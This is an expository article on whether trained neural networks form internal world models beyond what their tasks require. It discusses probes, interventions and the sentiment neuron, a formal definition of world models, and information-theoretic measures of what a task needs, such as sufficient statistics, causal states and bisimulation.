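# Do trained neural networks build world models their tasks do not need?

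## Trained networks, their internal representations and the question of excess

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it by showing it examples of a task, measuring the error in its outputs, and changing the numbers slightly to reduce that error. They mostly let the training procedure determine what happens between input and output. Researchers who later examine a trained network sometimes find that its internal state tracks facts about the world that produced the data, even though those facts were not in the training labels. Researchers have not settled how often this happens, how far it exceeds what the task needs, or whether the network's output depends on it.

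### How training works

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and most of them are weights on connections between simple units. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the basic design, which later networks refine. The units sit in layers, with the input at the bottom, the output at the top and "hidden" layers between. Each unit multiplies the values it receives from below by the connecting weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function to produce its activation. Activations vary with the input, but the weights are fixed once training ends. A representation is the pattern of activations that an input produces, considered in terms of the information it carries.

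Training also needs one number for how bad the outputs are, the loss. Rumelhart and colleagues used

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²,

where y is an output unit's actual value, d is the desired value, and the sum runs over all output units and all training cases. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight w, how E would respond to a small change in w (the derivative ∂E/∂w), and shifts w by −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε is a small step size. Back-propagation is an efficient way to get these derivatives, layer by layer from the output backwards.

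A language model predicts the next token, a short piece of text such as a word or a single character. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) formally describes the model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the next token given the earlier ones. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

In reinforcement learning, the network is a policy, a function from what an agent observes to what it does, and the environment returns a reward rather than a correct answer. Training makes actions more likely when high reward tends to follow them. Some of these systems have a separate module for predicting the environment. In those, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) remark in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, it is clear where the model is and how it got there. The puzzling cases are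 "model-free" policies, which have no such module but in which researchers still report map-like internal states.

### What the loss leaves open

The formula for E contains y and d but no term for the hidden units, which Rumelhart and colleagues defined as units whose desired states "are not specified by the task". For one demonstration, they used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all and 104 facts such as "Colin has aunt Jennifer". They trained a network on 100 of the facts. Given a person and a relationship, it had to turn on the output unit for the right relative. Six hidden units stood directly above the inputs for people. After training, one of them separated English from Italian, another encoded the person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of these categories appears in the input or the output, where each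 person has a separate unit. The network also got the four remaining facts right.

This is unrequested structure, meaning structure that is not part of the target output, even if it helps produce that output. Here it clearly helped. The experimenters shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, so a weight could stay large only if it kept reducing the error.

Very different internal representations could have produced the same loss, though. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked this out exactly for a linear network with two layers of weights, where the output is W₂W₁x and the hidden representation is W₁x. If we replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, the two changes cancel in the product. Every output stays the same, but the hidden representation becomes QW₁x.

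Their full description of the optimal solutions includes some that carry task-irrelevant parts of the input into the hidden layer and use the second layer to cancel the interference. For a task of placing items in a hierarchy, the three researchers chose weights that solve the task perfectly, yet the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, form a picture of an elephant.

So the loss permits excess, and whether excess appears depends on other constraints. In this linear setting, requiring the smallest possible weights removes the irrelevant input and determines how similar the network's internal representations of any two items are. Requiring the network to tolerate noise in its weights also forces task-specific representations, but requiring it to tolerate noise in the input or perform well on new data does not. The proofs cover only linear networks, but Braun and colleagues saw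 the same pattern in simulations of non-linear ones.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared two networks that turn pixel coordinates into the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from gradient descent. Because the inputs are pixel coordinates, each hidden unit's output across the grid can be viewed as an image. The evolved network kept the regularities of the skull image largely whole and separate, while the one from gradient descentRepresented them in redundant, mixed fragments. This is one toy domain, and Kumar and colleagues only conjecture that large models are similar. A follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), argues that representations organised like the evolved network's are rare among all those that solve a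 given problem. If so, good performance is weak evidence of how a network is organised internally, and researchers have to inspect its representations directly.

### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers usually train a probe, a simple and most often linear function, to read a chosen variable from a network's activations. The network stays frozen. If the probe does well on inputs it was not fitted to and passes some controls, discussed later, the information is present in an accessible form.

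A successful probe does not establish that the network uses the information. Li and colleagues give the counterexample of a variable encoded in one half of the activations when the later layers use only the other half. Researchers therefore test for use with an intervention, in which they deliberately change an internal activation and check whether the output changes as predicted.

Andreas used both tools on a toy problem that also shows why tracking things outside a text might help a network predict it. In the problem, three types of author write an encyclopedia. Type A believes one set of propositions, type B another, and type O believes everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single author and lists propositions that author believes. The author's type is a latent variable, meaning that it helps to generate the data but is not itself observed. A network predicting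 the next line from the previous few will do better if its state reflects the author's type.

Andreas trained a network on 10,000 such articles, with no author labels. A linear probe on its state at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy, which may well be the highest possible. If each token is one proposition and the two belief sets are disjoint and equally large, a type-O author will write five A's or five B's one time in sixteen. Even a perfect reader would then guess wrong, which would limit accuracy to about 98%. For the intervention, he set the network's initial state to the average state from type-A articles. It then generated A-type propositions 89% of the time.

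### The sentiment neuron

The best-known real case is older and comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The paper describes a recurrent network trained on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. The network read one byte at a time (in English, effectively one character), updating a running state of 4,096 units, and its only task was to predict the next byte. The training data did not include the star ratings that customers had attached to their reviews.

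The three researchers wanted to know whether such a low-level task could produce high-level features. They froze the network, ran labelled sentences from film reviews through it, and fitted a linear classifier to its final state. The classifier distinguished positive from negative sentences with 91.8% accuracy on a standard test, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where the previous best was 90.2%. The fitting method favoured classifiers that rely on few units, and according to OpenAI's own account, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), this one relied on surprisingly few. One unit was highly predictive by itself. After the network processed full-length film reviews from IMDB, that unit's values formed two well-separated clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A simple threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096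 units.

As the network reads, the unit's value jumps at words like "best" or "horrendous" and also shifts at the ends of phrases. In a complaint that nearly everything "got lost in the film", the value fell at "lost" and fell further at the end, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

Radford and colleagues then held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. At 1 the network wrote text such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 "A waste of time and money." The control was incomplete, since some of the negative samples also contain praise. Radford and colleagues suspect this is because five-star reviews outnumber one-star reviews by more than five to one in the training data. The direction of the effect is clear from the samples, but its size is unknown because the paper doesn't report how often the sentiment matched the forced value.

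Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, later questioned how special the unit was. They refitted the sentiment classifier twice, once without the unit and once with only the unit. The table gives accuracy in per cent on four sets of reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
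| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit barely changes accuracy, which even rises slightly on the Stanford sentences. Most of 1,000 randomly drawn sets of 100 units also beat the sentiment unit on the Stanford data. Radford and colleagues had suggested that nearly all the network's information about sentiment sits in one number. These results contradict that suggestion and show that the network holds the information redundantly across many units.

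Calling it "sentiment" is also a problem because the final state depends heavily on the last thing the network read. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence, the full classifier's accuracy dropped from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance.

None of this affects the intervention result, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the inputs to a classifier and left the language model alone. Their result is about where one can read sentiment, which is compatible with forced values of the unit changing the generated text. Li and colleagues treat the unit as a simple world model, which is roughly internal structure from which one can recover the state of the process behind the data, in this case the writer's mood. They mention the doubt in a footnote and call the results unclear. Neither team reports the obvious test of how much worse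 the network predicts characters with the unit disabled.

One unit probably stood out only because of this architecture. Radford and colleagues thought that the unit-by-unit arithmetic of their recurrent network might encourage it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a different arrangement in GPT-2 small, a language model with another architecture, where sentiment is represented by a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many activations. Various neurons contribute to it, including one that seems to respond to "however" after something negative.

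### Does knowing the sentiment help to predict characters?

Radford and colleagues did not train their network to identify sentiment, but its task of predicting text may still have required it. A reviewer who has complained for three sentences will probably go on complaining, so tracking sentiment helps predict which words come next. They offered this as a likely explanation, but called the matter open. The network's features did poorly on descriptions of images and videos, where a reviewer's mood is irrelevant, which is consistent with this explanation.

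Lipton, Vikram and McAuley (2015) had already come close to a direct test in *Generative Concatenative Nets Jointly Learn to Write and Classify Reviews*. They trained one character-level network on beer reviews and another that also received the reviewer's star rating with every character. They then compared perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next character, so lower is better. With the rating, mean perplexity per review fell from 4.23 to 2.94 and the median from 2.22 to 2.07.

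The direction of the result is believable, but its size is doubtful. Lipton and colleagues call perplexity brittle because a few badly predicted reviews can dominate the mean. The network with ratings also started from the finished weights of the one without, so it had more training. The median fell by about a tenth of a bit per character, or some 50 bits over a 500-character review. But a rating with ten possible values holds at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so knowing it could save a perfect predictor no more than that per review on average. Most of the improvement must therefore come from imperfections in the network without ratings. It may have needed more training, or it may have been failing to retain the reviewer's tone, which the second network received again at every step. In that second case, a unit that carries the tone forward is useful even though the earlier text already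 contains all the evidence.

The sentiment neuron is therefore unrequested structure. On this evidence it is probably not surplus structure, meaning structure beyond what a stated level of performance on a stated task requires. It is also not unused structure, which a probe can read but the output does not depend on, because forcing the neuron's value changes the text. Nobody in these studies checked whether the output depends on the other units from which Donnelly and Roegiest could read sentiment.

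In current models, too, probes can find information that the model does not act on. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that in all six language models tested, probes could read what the sender of a message wanted. But three of the six failed to act on it by default, for instance by giving unrequested feedback to someone who only wanted recognition. A good probe result is therefore not enough to infer that a model uses the information, although this finding does not show that the output ignores it altogether.

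Larger networks and harder tasks raise the same difficulties, with more at stake. Does training produce structure that the task doesn't need, or does the structure only seem unnecessary because nobody has worked out what the task requires? A network trained to predict characters also learned a usable classifier of opinions. How do networks acquire other abilities, including language, from tasks on which those abilities were never scored? What would researchers have to measure, inside a network or in its behaviour, to answer either question?

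## What counts as a world model inside a network

Researchers use "world model" for things as different as a robot's physics simulator and a single unit that tracks a reviewer's mood. Li and colleagues proposed their definition after seeing heated arguments in which neither side could tell what the other was claiming. The definition concerns what a network represents internally, regardless of how well it performs, and most of its detail is there to exclude trivial cases.

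### The definition, applied to a robot vacuum cleaner

Their example is an imaginary network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner using a camera. We treat the network as a function f from inputs to outputs and cut it at some layer. If f₁ is the part before the cut and f₂ is the part after it, then f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), so the input can influence the output only through the activations at the cut.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the vacuum cleaner |
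|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the real living room, with the robot in it |
| α | observation function, from W to X | the camera |
| X | input | camera images |
| Z | internal space | activations at the cut |
| Y | output | signals to the motors |
| M | the model | the robot's position on a simple floor plan |
| φ₁ | modelling function, from W to M | marking the real robot's position on the plan |
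| g | readout, from Z to M | a probe that turns activations into a position |

There are two routes from the living room to the floor plan. Someone with a tape measure can find the robot and mark its position, which gives φ₁(w) for the current state w of the room. Alternatively, the camera takes a picture, the early layers turn it into activations, and g reads a position from those. The network contains the world model M if the two routes agree for every state of the room:

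φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

If the robot is two metres from the left wall and one metre from the door, both routes have to give (2, 1). With an accurate tape measure, we can check this without a mathematical description of living rooms or cameras.

Real networks satisfy such equations only approximately, and Li and colleagues accept that. A readout that clearly beats chance may be evidence of a world model that explains part of the network's behaviour, with rules of thumb explaining the rest. Researchers have reported this mixture in networks trained on the board game Othello.

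### Why the maps must be simple

Without limits on φ₁ and g, every network has a world model under this definition. For any g, such as the sum of all the activations, we can define φ₁ as the function that maps the state of the room to the number produced by passing the camera's image through the network and then applying g. The two routes then agree by construction, even if that number doesn't represent anything in particular about the room.

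Even with a sensible M, such as the robot's position, g must also be restricted. An unlimited g could reconstruct the camera image from the activations and then compute M from the image. This would work in any network that hasn't discarded the image, even an untrained one, so success would mostly show that the image contains the information needed to compute M. Li and colleagues therefore require φ₁ and g to come from classes of simple functions that the investigator specifies in advance. The usual choice for g is linear functions. A stricter class allows only the value of a single unit, and a looser one allows small two-layer networks.

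Philosophers faced the same problem in explaining when a physical system carries out a computation. Early answers required only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, and a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many that this was too easy to satisfy (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). One response was to require that the mapping also preserve causal relations, so that changing part of the system has the effect that the corresponding change would have in the computation.

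Even so, g still needs to be limited. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible function may translate a network's activations into an algorithm's variables, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, even under interventions that copy in values from other inputs. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input.

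Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations on real language models. In the task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. They copied the activations that supposedly hold this variable from one sentence into another, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. With a flexible non-linear translation, the check succeeded 100% of the time in networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear translations came close to 100% only in a fully trained model.

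In practice, flexible translations did not fit every candidate algorithm. On a simpler task, one of the three stayed at about 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a translation with too little capacity. Their results still show that a successful intervention means little unless the translation g is simple.

### Learned, emergent, causal and local models

Even with simple maps, the bare definition includes uninteresting cases. Li and colleagues add conditions to address these, and each condition also precisely defines a word that researchers tend to use loosely.

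**Learned.** A world model is learned if no comparably simple function reads M straight from the input. Suppose a weight bobs on a spring, a sensor records its height at regular intervals, and a network learns to predict the next reading. A probe that finds the weight's velocity inside the network seems to have found something the sensor never measured. But if x₀ and x₁ are successive heights relative to the rest position, taken Δ seconds apart, and the weight oscillates at angular frequency ω, then its velocity at the first reading is

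v = ω (x₁ − x₀ cos ωΔ) / sin ωΔ.

Since ω and Δ are constants, this is a linear function of two inputs. The network has a model of the weight's state, but it did not learn that model.

Li and colleagues make the general point with Takens's reconstruction theorem, a result about dynamical systems from around 1980. If a smooth system's state has n dimensions and a single quantity is recorded from it, then under mild conditions any 2n + 1 successive readings together contain a smooth, invertible image of the entire state. This image may be distorted, so a linear probe on the raw readings won't always find the state, and a network that removes the distortion has done some computation. Showing only that the activations contain a smooth, invertible image of the hidden system doesn't establish that the network did this computation, because the raw readings already contain such an image.

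Some of the information that probes find in language models may already be present in the statistics of text. Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes on the language model Llama-2 recover the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures, but Li and colleagues doubted that this showed a learned world model. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested this doubt with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers summarising which words each word tends to appear near. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name, without passing the name through a network, and fitted the same kind of linear probe. The probe explained 50–59% of the variance in coordinates and 42–57% in year of death, compared with 87% and 78% for Llama-2-7B.

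A linear probe on averaged word vectors is a linear function of how often each word occurs in the name, so this probe comes close to directly testing the "learned" condition. A good part of the published result fails that test. The rest passes, but Barenholtz found that Llama-2's advantage lay mostly in getting the right country or century, and that advantage could still come from richer word associations. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) supports that explanation with a theory in which simple correlations between words produce map-like and timeline-like arrangements. The proofs cover only word-vector models, but the predictions also held in larger language models.

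**Emergent.** A world model is emergent if no simple function reads M from the output. A network that outputs sentiment labels fails, because it obviously has to work out the sentiment somewhere along the way. (Other researchers call an ability emergent when it appears suddenly during training, which is a separate matter.)

*Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) contains a case that less obviously fails the condition. The network predicts how the state of a game-like environment will change, and its training loss has an added term for how well a linear probe reads variables such as the player's vertical position and velocity from the hidden state. As expected, the added term made those variables easier to read. The case fails the condition only if we count the probe's reading as part of the output, which seems right, since the loss depends on it.

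A world model is **causal** if the output depends on it, which nothing so far requires. In the strongest case, M is causally complete: it determines the whole output, so f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z)) for some function φ₂. For the vacuum cleaner, the position on the plan would determine the motor signals. Li and colleagues think this is possible for networks trained on toy problems such as modular (clock) arithmetic, but unlikely ever to occur in ChatGPT. In the weaker version, M only has to determine one aspect of the output, such as whether the robot turns left. The sentiment neuron is causal in this weaker sense because it influences the tone of the text, though it doesn't determine the next character.

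These equations can also hold by coincidence. Suppose the activations contain two copies of the robot's position, and the later layers use only the second. The copies agree on every real camera image, so the first predicts the motor signals perfectly even though it has no influence on them. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing the equation on activations that no real input produces, for instance by changing one copy and leaving the other alone. Redundancy can also make the effect of a world model that the network does use look weaker than it is. If an intervention edits only part of that world model, the unedited part still carries the original information to the output.

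A world model is **local** if the equations hold only for some states of the world. The vacuum cleaner's floor plan might work in the living room but fail on the stairs. Li and colleagues use the example of a 2021 study by other researchers, which gave a language model English descriptions of actions in a small, constrained domain and found evidence that its activations represented the resulting situation. There is no evidence that this structure did anything when the model read about other subjects, so the study doesn't support a claim that it models the world in general. Unlike the other conditions, this one relaxes the definition. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

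### State models, transition models and behaviour

So far, this section has discussed state models, which represent the current state of the world. In reinforcement learning, "world model" usually means a transition model. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) expresses this as state transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), where P is the chance that the world moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of work on robotic manipulation, describes the definition as unsettled but sees a consensus that world models should capture the consequences of actions and so predict future states. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives a stricter definition of a world model as a compressed model of how the states of the physical world change, built with finite computing resources.

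A robot vacuum cleaner whose network's activations give its position on the floor plan has a state model. It has a transition model only if it can also predict where moving half a metre forwards would put it. Li and colleagues leave transitions to future work. They note that a network trained as a simulator is just another f in their notation, and may or may not contain a simple M.

Under a behavioural definition, a system has a world model if its outputs follow the rules of the world accurately enough, whatever happens inside the network. Researchers can apply such a definition without using a probe or deciding which functions are simple, and it works for systems whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

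A lookup table for tic-tac-toe shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose the table gives a perfect next move for every sequence of moves that leaves the game unfinished. It has 294,778 entries, although the game has only 4,520 unfinished positions, because different sequences can lead to the same position. The table's behaviour is flawless. Li and colleagues use a similar table that returns the next board position. They think it is unhelpful to say that their table has a model of the game, and they take this as a reason to look inside a network.

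Their bare definition doesn't exclude the table, however. If we build the table as a network with one hidden unit per stored sequence, a linear g exists, because it can map each unit to the contents of every square after that unit's sequence. A normal probing experiment would still fail, because a probe fitted on half of the sequences learns nothing about the units for the other half.

The table also fails the "learned" condition. Encode the input as 81 numbers, one for each combination of turn and square, with a 1 wherever a player moved. For any square, add up the entries for the first player's turns and subtract those for the second player's. The result is 1, −1 or 0, depending on who occupies the square. The board is therefore a linear function of the input. (That wouldn't work in Othello, where moves flip pieces already on the board.)

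The table of replies contains no transition model, because nothing in it computes the position that follows a move. Someone has to supply the updated sequence every time. The version that returns the next board behaves like a perfect transition model. It would still fail the definition in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, even if that definition, which is meant for the physical world, were applied to games, because a separate entry for every sequence compresses nothing. Its board model also isn't emergent, because the board is in its output.

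The difference matters when conditions change. If a game starts with two pieces already on the board and no record of who moved when, the table has no entry for it, but a program that tracks the board can still work. Li and colleagues make the same point about networks, where the dispute is often about whether good performance will extend to untested situations.

### How much is left to the investigator

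One objection is that someone has to decide what "simple" means. Li and colleagues partly concede this. When nobody can describe W mathematically, they suggest restricting φ₁ to "human-interpretable" functions, a family they call somewhat vague. In practice, φ₁ is often a group of people labelling examples.

Whether a category meets the "learned" condition also depends on how the data are encoded. Rumelhart and colleagues' family-tree network has a separate input unit for each person, so we can write any property of a person as a linear function of the input by assigning the right number to each unit. Taken literally, the condition therefore excludes every category the network discovered, including nationality and generation. If the inputs were photographs of the same people, the same hidden units would probably meet the condition.

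As a control for awkward comparisons like this, Li and colleagues suggest replacing f₁ with a random function into the same space and checking whether an equally simple readout still works. With six random numbers per person, a linear cut would seldom separate the English from the Italians, so the network had contributed to the separation.

The investigator also chooses M. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts the view that a world model should mirror reality with the view that it should serve as a map for action. A hunting tiger, for example, needs to know where its prey is but doesn't need to simulate every particle. On the second view, the models of bats and bees would share structure only where their ways of life overlap, and neither model would be more correct. So failing to find the floor plan a human would draw is weak evidence that a network has no map, since the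 network's map may divide the room differently.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the assumption of linearity there is no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. But their data suggest a partial remedy. As training progressed, simpler and simpler maps were enough to match the algorithm, so the simplest class of functions that works carries information about what a network has learned. Because of the objection, claims about world models have to be made relative to a stated M and a stated class of readouts. A claim that leaves those out is hard to test or disprove.

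### Unrequested, unused and surplus structure

The "emergent" condition corresponds roughly to unrequested structure, though it is stricter. The family-tree network's task did not require it to output nationality, but the answer to every question is a relative from the same family, so adding up the output units for the Italians reveals the person's nationality. The person's generation fits the condition better, because the same relative can be the right answer for people of different generations. The "causal" condition separates structure the network uses from structure it does not use.

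None of these conditions by itself shows that a representation is more than the task needs, because none of them concerns how well the network has to perform. The network's representation of the robot's position may be learned, emergent and causal, and also necessary for cleaning the room. Suppose the network also represents the colour of the sofa, and the robot swerves slightly when it passes a red one, with no effect on how clean the floor gets. That representation could meet the same conditions even though the robot doesn't need it to clean the room.

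Failing the causal test seems to be better evidence of surplus, but it shows only that the network doesn't use one particular copy of the information. In the example with two copies of the position, the later layers don't use the first copy, but the robot still needs the position and gets it from the second.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a system represents something only relative to a task for which it uses the information, and objects that this makes claims about representation less general. Questions about surplus can't avoid this loss of generality, because they depend on what a particular task needs. Even Harding's criterion is not enough to answer them, since a system can use information for a task that it could do equally well without that information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish whether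 information is useful for a goal from whether it is easy to decode and whether the system uses it. In their example, a rat is looking for food in a maze, and details of the walls' texture may be linearly decodable from its neurons but useless for finding the way. The same details become useful if the rat is looking for a good place to climb out.

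## What a task requires and what exceeds it

Whether the texture of a maze's walls is surplus for a hungry rat depends on what finding the food requires. For the simplest kind of task, statistics has an exact definition of "required". Suppose a network receives an input X and has to predict a target Y. A statistic T(X) is any function of the input. It is sufficient if it predicts Y as well as the whole input does:

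P(Y | T(X)) = P(Y | X).

The input is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone rules out very little. A minimal sufficient statistic is one we can compute from every other sufficient statistic. It has the same value for two inputs exactly when they give the same probabilities for Y.

We can measure the size of T in bits by its entropy, H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t), which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out the value of T.

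### An example with four bits

Suppose the input is four independent fair bits, b₁ to b₄, and the task is to report b₁ XOR b₂, which is 1 if the first two bits differ and 0 if they match. The minimal sufficient statistic is the answer, which takes 1 bit. A representation that holds both b₁ and b₂ has 2 bits, so its surplus is 1 bit. One that holds all four has a surplus of 3 bits.

These figures apply just before the output, where the network has already done the computation. In earlier layers, the requirement is larger. A layer that can only pass on or drop individual bits has to keep both b₁ and b₂, because if either were missing, the network could only guess the answer. That layer therefore needs 2 bits, even though the answer has only 1.

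A unit that adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold cannot compute the XOR of two bits, but two layers of such units can. In the first layer, one unit detects whether at least one bit is 1 and another detects whether both are. The next layer subtracts the second result from the first to get the answer. Together the two first-layer units give the number of ones. If the four possible inputs are equally likely, this number is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so the first layer carries 1.5 bits of information, compared with 2 bits in the input and 1 bit in the answer. It can't carry only 1 bit, because then at least one of its units would have to compute XOR by itself.

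Adding a second output, "report the third bit", changes what the task requires. The table shows this change and how much surplus a layer has if it holds all four bits.

| Layer | Required for XOR | Surplus | Required for XOR and b₃ | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can only copy or drop bits | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| One layer of threshold units | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Just before the output | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

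The layer's contents are the same under both tasks, but b₃ has gone from surplus to required.

Duplicating information does not increase entropy. A layer whose fifty units all encode the same 1-bit answer still holds only 1 bit, so it has more units than the task needs but no extra information.

### Data, loss and performance level

What a task requires also depends on which inputs occur. If b₁ and b₂ match in all the data, the answer is always 0 and the network needs no information about the input.

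The requirement also depends on the loss. Suppose the labels are noisy and equal b₁ XOR b₂ 90% of the time when b₃ is 1, but only 60% when b₃ is 0. If we score accuracy, the best guess is b₁ XOR b₂ in either case, so the requirement is still 1 bit. The logarithmic loss used for language models also requires the network to get the probability right. The probability that the label is 1 takes four equally common values (0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1), so the requirement is 2 bits.

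*An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* points out that, for sequences, a statistic that preserves all the probabilities supports the best strategy under any reasonable loss. That makes it a safe choice, but it may hold more information than a particular loss requires.

A lower standard of performance reduces the requirement. If 75% accuracy on the original XOR task is enough, a noisy unit that gives the right answer three times out of four will do. Such a unit carries only about 0.19 bits of information about the input, and 50% accuracy requires none.

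Whether a real model's representation is complete can depend on the choice of level. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, built a synthetic environment with a coefficient that stays constant throughout an episode and can be inferred from the relation between successive frames, but not from any single frame. Vakalis calculated that tracking the coefficient accounts for only 0.32–0.35% of the loss in next-token prediction. A linear readout of products of successive frames recovered the coefficient with an R² of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. But probes couldn't recover it from any of the five models trained without it as a target.

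The models could have stored the coefficient. When Vakalis added it as a prediction target, a probe recovered it with an R² of 0.78 in one training run. A second run succeeded only after Vakalis increased the weight on the new target tenfold. Vakalis calls this analysis exploratory, and it covers one environment. Still, the classification is clear, because the coefficient is required for the lowest possible loss but not for a loss within half a per cent of it.

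### Sequences and the time horizon

For sequences, the input is the history so far and the target is the future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories in the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal states predict as well as the complete history. They also proved that any other grouping that predicts equally well must divide histories at least as finely, apart from histories of probability zero. The causal states are therefore a minimal sufficient statistic, and their entropy is the memory the best possible prediction requires.

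This quantity doesn't measure how unpredictable a sequence is. Fair coin tosses are as unpredictable as possible, but past tosses don't help predict future ones, so there is one causal state and the requirement is 0 bits.

A task can require more information than the past gives about the future. Suppose there are two kinds of weather, and each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.9. The causal state is today's weather, which takes 1 bit, yet knowing the past removes only about 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the future. The other 0.47 bits are still required, because a forecaster who forgets today's weather, even partly, will make worse forecasts.

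Predicting futures of all lengths is the hardest version of the task, and it requires the causal states. With a shorter horizon, we may be able to merge some of them. For example, a lamp might repeat the pattern off, off, on. To predict one step ahead, we only have to distinguish histories followed by "off" from those followed by "on", which takes 0.92 bits. To predict two steps ahead, we have to know which of the three positions in the pattern the lamp has reached, which takes 1.58 bits.

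A network scored only on the next step may still have to keep track of all three positions. If it is recurrent, it reads each symbol once and carries forward only its own state. If that state records only that "off" comes next, then after seeing "off" the network can't predict whether the next symbol is "off" or "on". A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, can avoid this problem by using the earlier symbols again.

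Vakalis uses "task closure" to mean the smallest set of coordinates needed to answer a given family of questions up to an explicit time horizon. Each reading of a sine wave is a single number, but predicting the next readings requires two, just as predicting the motion of a weight on a spring requires its height and velocity. The closure also depends on which states occur in the data and which functions may serve as coordinates. Without a horizon, it reduces to the ordinary minimal sufficient statistic.

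### The computing budget

Both definitions are about probabilities and ignore how hard the statistic is to compute. This matters for a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short seed into a long sequence that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. With a 128-bit seed, an observer with unlimited computing power could work out the seed from enough of the sequence and predict everything that follows, using up to 128 bits of memory to do so. An observer with realistic computing power can do no better than treat the sequence as coin tosses, which requires no memory.

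*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of information for observers with limited computing time. It counts the structure that such an observer can learn in the time available and excludes whatever still looks random.

A tighter budget doesn't always reduce the requirement. In the XOR example, a layer of threshold units needed 1.5 bits because it couldn't finish the computation.

### Control

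An agent that only has to act well can often ignore details that a predictor has to represent. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister et al., 2020) uses the example of driving. A network trained to reconstruct the camera's images has to represent cloud shapes and architectural details, but driving depends mostly on the direction of the road and the positions of the other cars.

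They formalise this with bisimulation, an older idea that groups together states with the same consequences for reward. States s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if, for every action a and every group G of equivalent states,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a).

The first condition compares immediate rewards, and the second compares the chances of ending up in each group. The second condition keeps distinctions that matter only later. A patch of ice 200 metres ahead doesn't affect the reward now, but it changes where braking will lead, so roads with and without the ice go into different groups. Two views that differ only in their clouds go into the same group.

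In practice, exact equality is too strict, since any tiny difference in reward separates two states. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the distance between states by adding up differences in reward and in what follows, and they analyse the effect of merging states that lie within a chosen tolerance of each other. A larger tolerance gives fewer groups but a weaker guarantee about how well the agent can do. The tolerance corresponds to the accuracy level for XOR.

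Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to transition models. Their starting point is the Bellman update, which planners use to estimate how good a state is:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)].

Here policy π chooses the action A, r is the immediate reward, v estimates the value of the next state S′, and γ is a factor below 1 that discounts this estimate. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they produce the same update for every pair of policy and function from those sets.

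Suppose v gives the kitchen and the hall the same value. A model that predicts the hall whenever the robot would enter the kitchen gets the transition wrong but still produces the correct update. If we add a function that values the two rooms differently, that model is no longer acceptable.

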